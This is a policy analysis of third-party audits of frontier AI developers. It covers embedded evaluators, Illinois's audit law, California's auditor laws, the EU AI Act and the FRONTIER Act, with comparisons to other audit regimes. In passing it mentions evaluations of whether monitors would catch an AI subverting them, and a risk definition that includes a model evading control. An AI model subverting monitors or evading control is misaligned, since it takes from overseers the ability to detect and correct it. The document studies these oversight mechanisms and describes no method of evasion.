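Outside evaluators can persuade a company to change its methods. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it estimated how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately trained it for harm. Outside reviewers, including METR, studied the methods over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them, recorded which ones, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. An auditor could later use this record to check whether OpenAI had made the changes it said it had adopted, and whether its reasons for rejecting the others still made sense.

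The same procedure would suit embedded evaluators. A developer could promise to answer every serious finding in writing before the next release, without giving the evaluator a veto. Even regulators who can compel a company to act don't always do so in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's review. An AI developer that is free to ignore its evaluators could easily leave a similar number of findings unresolved.

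### First results, and the other developers

The October test of OpenAI's monitoring systems was among the first published results from evaluators working inside a developer after the summer's incidents. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It described both as external reviews, so they don't clearly show what the embedded team can do. Apollo has promised two reports on OpenAI, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion.

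Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in the pilot exercise that METR began in February 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. This let METR apply the same process to four competitors, which none of the newer arrangements does.

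xAI has given METR access to models and free use of them, according to METR, but it was not part of that exercise. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the Accord, yet none of the three appears to have announced an embedded evaluator by mid-November.

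## Laws that require audits of AI developers

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require them nationally. Unlike the voluntary White House Accord, the Illinois law and the federal bill specify what the auditor examines and what happens to a company that refuses. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. The table compares these measures with the EU's AI Act and lists the FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check separately.

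| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers must take part? | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500m | None | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn over three years | Frontier developers with revenue above $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn over three years |
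| What does the assessor examine? | Compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the Act, and systemic risks | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
| Who licenses the assessor? | Nobody | A state agency | Nobody, but the Commission can appoint experts | Nobody | The Commerce Department |
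| Who pays? | The developer | Usually the audited company | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The developer | The developer hires the assessor |
| Who sees the report? | The state and the public, with redactions | The audited company | The Commission | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department in full | The government in full; the public with redactions |
| What follows a failure? | A fine of up to $1m, then up to $3m | The auditor can lose its status | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, restrictions or recall | Fines of up to $1m a day | Publicity, and an emergency order if the danger is imminent |

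### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it. The law closely follows California's and New York's, and its main addition is an audit requirement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later.

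The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. 10,000 chips each performing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 290 days to reach that total. A company that has trained such a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must also hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these requirements.

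This is a compliance audit. Besides the framework, the auditor has to check the reports the developer publishes with each new model, the summaries it sends the state about risks from internal use, and whether it has made misleading statements. But the developer sets its own risk thresholds, so it could pass with a lax framework.

Illinois does not license auditors. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The audit clause has no rule on rotating auditors and does not expressly ban them from selling the developer other services. A developer can therefore replace an auditor it finds too strict, as plants in Gujarat could under the old system.

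The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The clause doesn't mention staff or computer systems. An auditor who wanted to question an engineer, or run a search across every training log, might have to argue that "materials" covers this.

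Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the developer can redact the report even if they ask to see it. The state may therefore be unable to judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

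In Illinois, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any important deviations, but the law sets no pass mark. Only the attorney general can then take the company to court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even if every breach led to the maximum penalty, a $3 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than that to the developer, and releasing a model two months early could be worth far more. Illinois will probably have to rely on the embarrassment of a bad audit report to deter such breaches.

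### California and New York

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither New York's RAISE Act nor SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, requires audits. Both laws require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. A bill published by the New York State Senate would amend the state's general business law to define a "third party verifier" as a party that a large developer hires to verify that the developer complies with its own framework. Legislators referred the bill to a committee.

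California has started by regulating the auditors. SB 813, one of two laws the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can become an *independent verification organisation* (IVO). IVO status is a form of accreditation in ISO's sense of the word. The agency will consider applicants' expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and must have procedures for suspending IVOs that fall short. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess.

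Under the law, no developer has to hire an IVO, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that volunteers gets little in return. If someone sues it for harm caused by its AI, the audit is relevant but does not settle the case. The state will also learn little about developers, because IVOs must report every year on their own methods and funding but don't have to send the state their findings about a company.

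The other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who sells certain AI audits, whether or not they are an IVO. From January 2029 they must appear on a public registry, pay a fee and give clients a signed report, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. An earlier version of the bill would have created a list costing the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

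Legislators weakened the bill's limits on job moves between auditors and developers. Earlier drafts barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. It also bars audits where a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the developer soon after finishing a favourable report.

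### Enforcement without an audit

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and can require access to a model through its interface or source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its recall.

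For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 200 times Illinois's highest penalty. However, the Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit. Most of its extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must choose which companies to investigate, and a developer that attracts no suspicion may never be inspected.

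An American state can also sue a developer before any audit system exists. A lawsuit gives the state some of an auditor's powers, because a court can order the company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. But a state usually sues only after it learns of a problem, often because someone has already been harmed. A yearly audit could find a problem that nobody outside the company suspected.

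### Compliance audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their draft Great American AI Act. Under that draft, licensed verifiers would have checked both compliance and adequacy at large developers twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act separates the two checks and applies the adequacy check only to the biggest companies.

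The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines three tiers of AI developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a *frontier developer* and must publish a report with each new model. A *large* frontier developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A *very large* one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill covers only the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and spares start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

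The federal test would cover some companies that the Illinois test would not, such as one that spends billions on training but has only begun to sell its product. Neither would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells nothing, however dangerous its models. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

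Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit, starting a year after the bill became law. Much of the wording matches Illinois's, including the rules on competence, financial interests and fees. There are three useful differences:

- The auditor's right of access expressly includes staff, records and systems.
- The Commerce Department would receive an unredacted copy of any report that the developer publishes with redactions.
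- Each day of a violation counts separately, so a breach that lasted 90 days could cost up to $90 million.

The daily penalty is a much stronger deterrent than Illinois's penalty. But if auditors caught one breach in four, a $90 million penalty would deter only breaches worth less than $22.5 million to the developer.

### Who would judge adequacy, and by what test

Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The department's role would be similar to that of CMS, which approves hospital accreditors. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. The department would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

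The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

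Illinois leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer, so this definition is an advance. But it gives a verifier little guidance. In the simplest reading, a model with expected benefits *B* and a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* is acceptable if

B > p × L

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the probability of disaster is below 5%, so a verifier who estimates 1% would pass it and one who estimates 10% would fail it. Nobody has enough experience of such disasters to show which of them is right.

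The test could also excuse a developer that omits a cheap safeguard. If a $1 million filter would halve a 1% probability of disaster, it would prevent $5 billion of expected losses. But the model would pass without the filter because its benefits already exceed its risks. A stricter rule would also require the developer to adopt every safeguard worth its cost. The Commerce Department could perhaps add this when it writes minimum requirements for frameworks.

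Supporters see the lack of detailed technical rules as an advantage. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, which lets the rules change as AI does. Fathom, the group that developed the IVO model, wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods. Its Washington Examiner essay, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares verification to a crash test. That comparison is too generous to the bill, which has no equivalent of a crash test's standard dummy and fixed speed. Two IVOs could test the same model in different ways and judge it by different estimates of risk.

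### From a bad finding to a consequence

An IVO would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it planned to fix any weaknesses, and the IVO would then have 7 days to say whether the plan was good enough. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to report this within a week. This partly matches Brundage and colleagues' idea that findings should expire.

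The bill doesn't clearly require a developer to accept the IVO's recommendations. Its fines apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or missing a deadline. If the IVO reported that a company's safeguards were inadequate, and the company replied on time that it intended to change very little, the public would eventually see a redacted report, but the company might not be fined. The department's regulations could change this, since the bill requires the department to specify when corrective action is mandatory.

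The main exception is imminent danger. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. No comparable power backs the warnings of the embedded evaluators working at Anthropic or OpenAI.

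### Checks on the verifiers

Very large developers would still choose their own IVOs, so an IVO would have a reason to please its client. The Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The rules would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for industry ties. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would study the market every year, including how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

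An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rewards accuracy to some extent, as the bonus in Gujarat did. But it may also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find. And disasters are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years by luck.

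The Commerce Department could reduce the role of luck by ordering extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These assessments resemble CMS's validation surveys, but the bill sets no minimum number. CMS stopped its surveys for years, and the department could likewise order no extra assessments if it is busy.

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic risks unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection seems too broad, because it covers gross carelessness as well as honest mistakes, and careless accountants have no such protection.

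Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, favours government review over private verification. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for fees or goodwill, and the hospital evidence shows no clear advantage for private inspectors over public ones. But the government would struggle to match the salaries that METR and the developers offer. A small government team could instead repeat a sample of the IVOs' work, which would need far fewer experts than doing all of it.

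### OpenAI's support, state law and the bill's prospects

OpenAI supports the bill's independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The position is consistent with its interests, since it already pays some of the cost of outside review and a federal law would make its largest competitors do so too.

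The bill could also benefit developers by barring states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on them concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" could suggest that existing state laws survive. California's two auditor laws might survive, because they mostly regulate auditors.

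A single national standard would save companies from duplicate audits. It could also leave a period with no mandatory audits, because the bill's ban on state rules would start before the federal audits do. If the bill became law in June 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audits in January 2028, and the first federal compliance audits would not be due until June 2028.

This part of the bill has opponents in Obernolte's own party. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in response to the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. If the bill has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse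 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some automated systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. For each group of candidates, the auditor calculates

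impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer has to publish that ratio, but the law sets no minimum. An employer could keep using software with a very low ratio, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software. The rules cover only software that plays a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. So an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that its software is exempt, or doesn't use such software.

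Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit system. The law didn't clearly define who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors.

Enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller reviewed it in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right department. The city had relied mainly on complaints, but rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved.

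Illinois's law avoids the worst of these problems. It determines which companies are covered by their revenue and computing power, which are much easier to establish than how heavily a manager relies on a score, and it covers so few companies that a missing audit report would be obvious. But neither law specifies an audit result that would stop a company from using or releasing a product.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

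The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the rules on independence are stricter than Illinois's. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and must be replaced after ten years.

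Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several had received negative opinions. Under the Commission's rules, failing a single obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform that received one wasn't necessarily ignoring the law. The opinions show that auditors chosen and paid by a client will sometimes report failures. It probably helped that the Act lists specific duties and that a regulator reads the reports. A platform without a fully positive opinion has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't follow a recommendation.

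The audits are less informative about whether platforms control the larger risks they pose to society. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, and auditors have few outside benchmarks for judging which measures qualify. IVOs would have the same difficulty judging "acceptable levels" of mitigation.

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. This fine also didn't result from an audit. The Commission had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published one. A regulator that can investigate on its own can act before an audit is finished, and auditors know that it may later find problems they missed.

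### The defence department's shortage of assessors

Mandatory audits also require enough auditors. In 2019 the US defence department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme to check that its suppliers protect sensitive information. Suppliers had vouched for their own security, and many had overstated it. The department first planned for outside assessors to certify all of its roughly 300,000 suppliers, but almost no such assessors existed.

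In 2021 the department scaled the plan back and let most suppliers assess themselves. It later estimated that about 76,600 would still need an outside certificate. By late 2025 there were about 80 authorised assessment firms. Certificates last three years, so each firm would have to average about 320 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The rules also bar firms from certifying suppliers they have recently advised, which protects independence but leaves each supplier with fewer firms to choose from.

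Haste can also lower the quality of assessors. In January 2025 the department's inspector general reported that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorising assessment firms. The department still scheduled outside certification to become a general condition of many contracts from November 2026, seven years after it announced the scheme.

AI developers would need far fewer assessments than suppliers do under CMMC, since perhaps ten companies are large enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but each assessment would be much harder. A CMMC assessor checks a supplier against 110 published security requirements, while an IVO would have to judge whether a new kind of model could cause a disaster. Most of the people qualified to make that judgment are employed by developers or a few small nonprofits, and the bill's independence rules might disqualify some of them.

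The bill would not require very large developers to hire an IVO until a year after the department had licensed the first one with capacity for the work. This would spare them a deadline they couldn't meet, but if no qualified firm applied for a license, the adequacy assessments would never begin.
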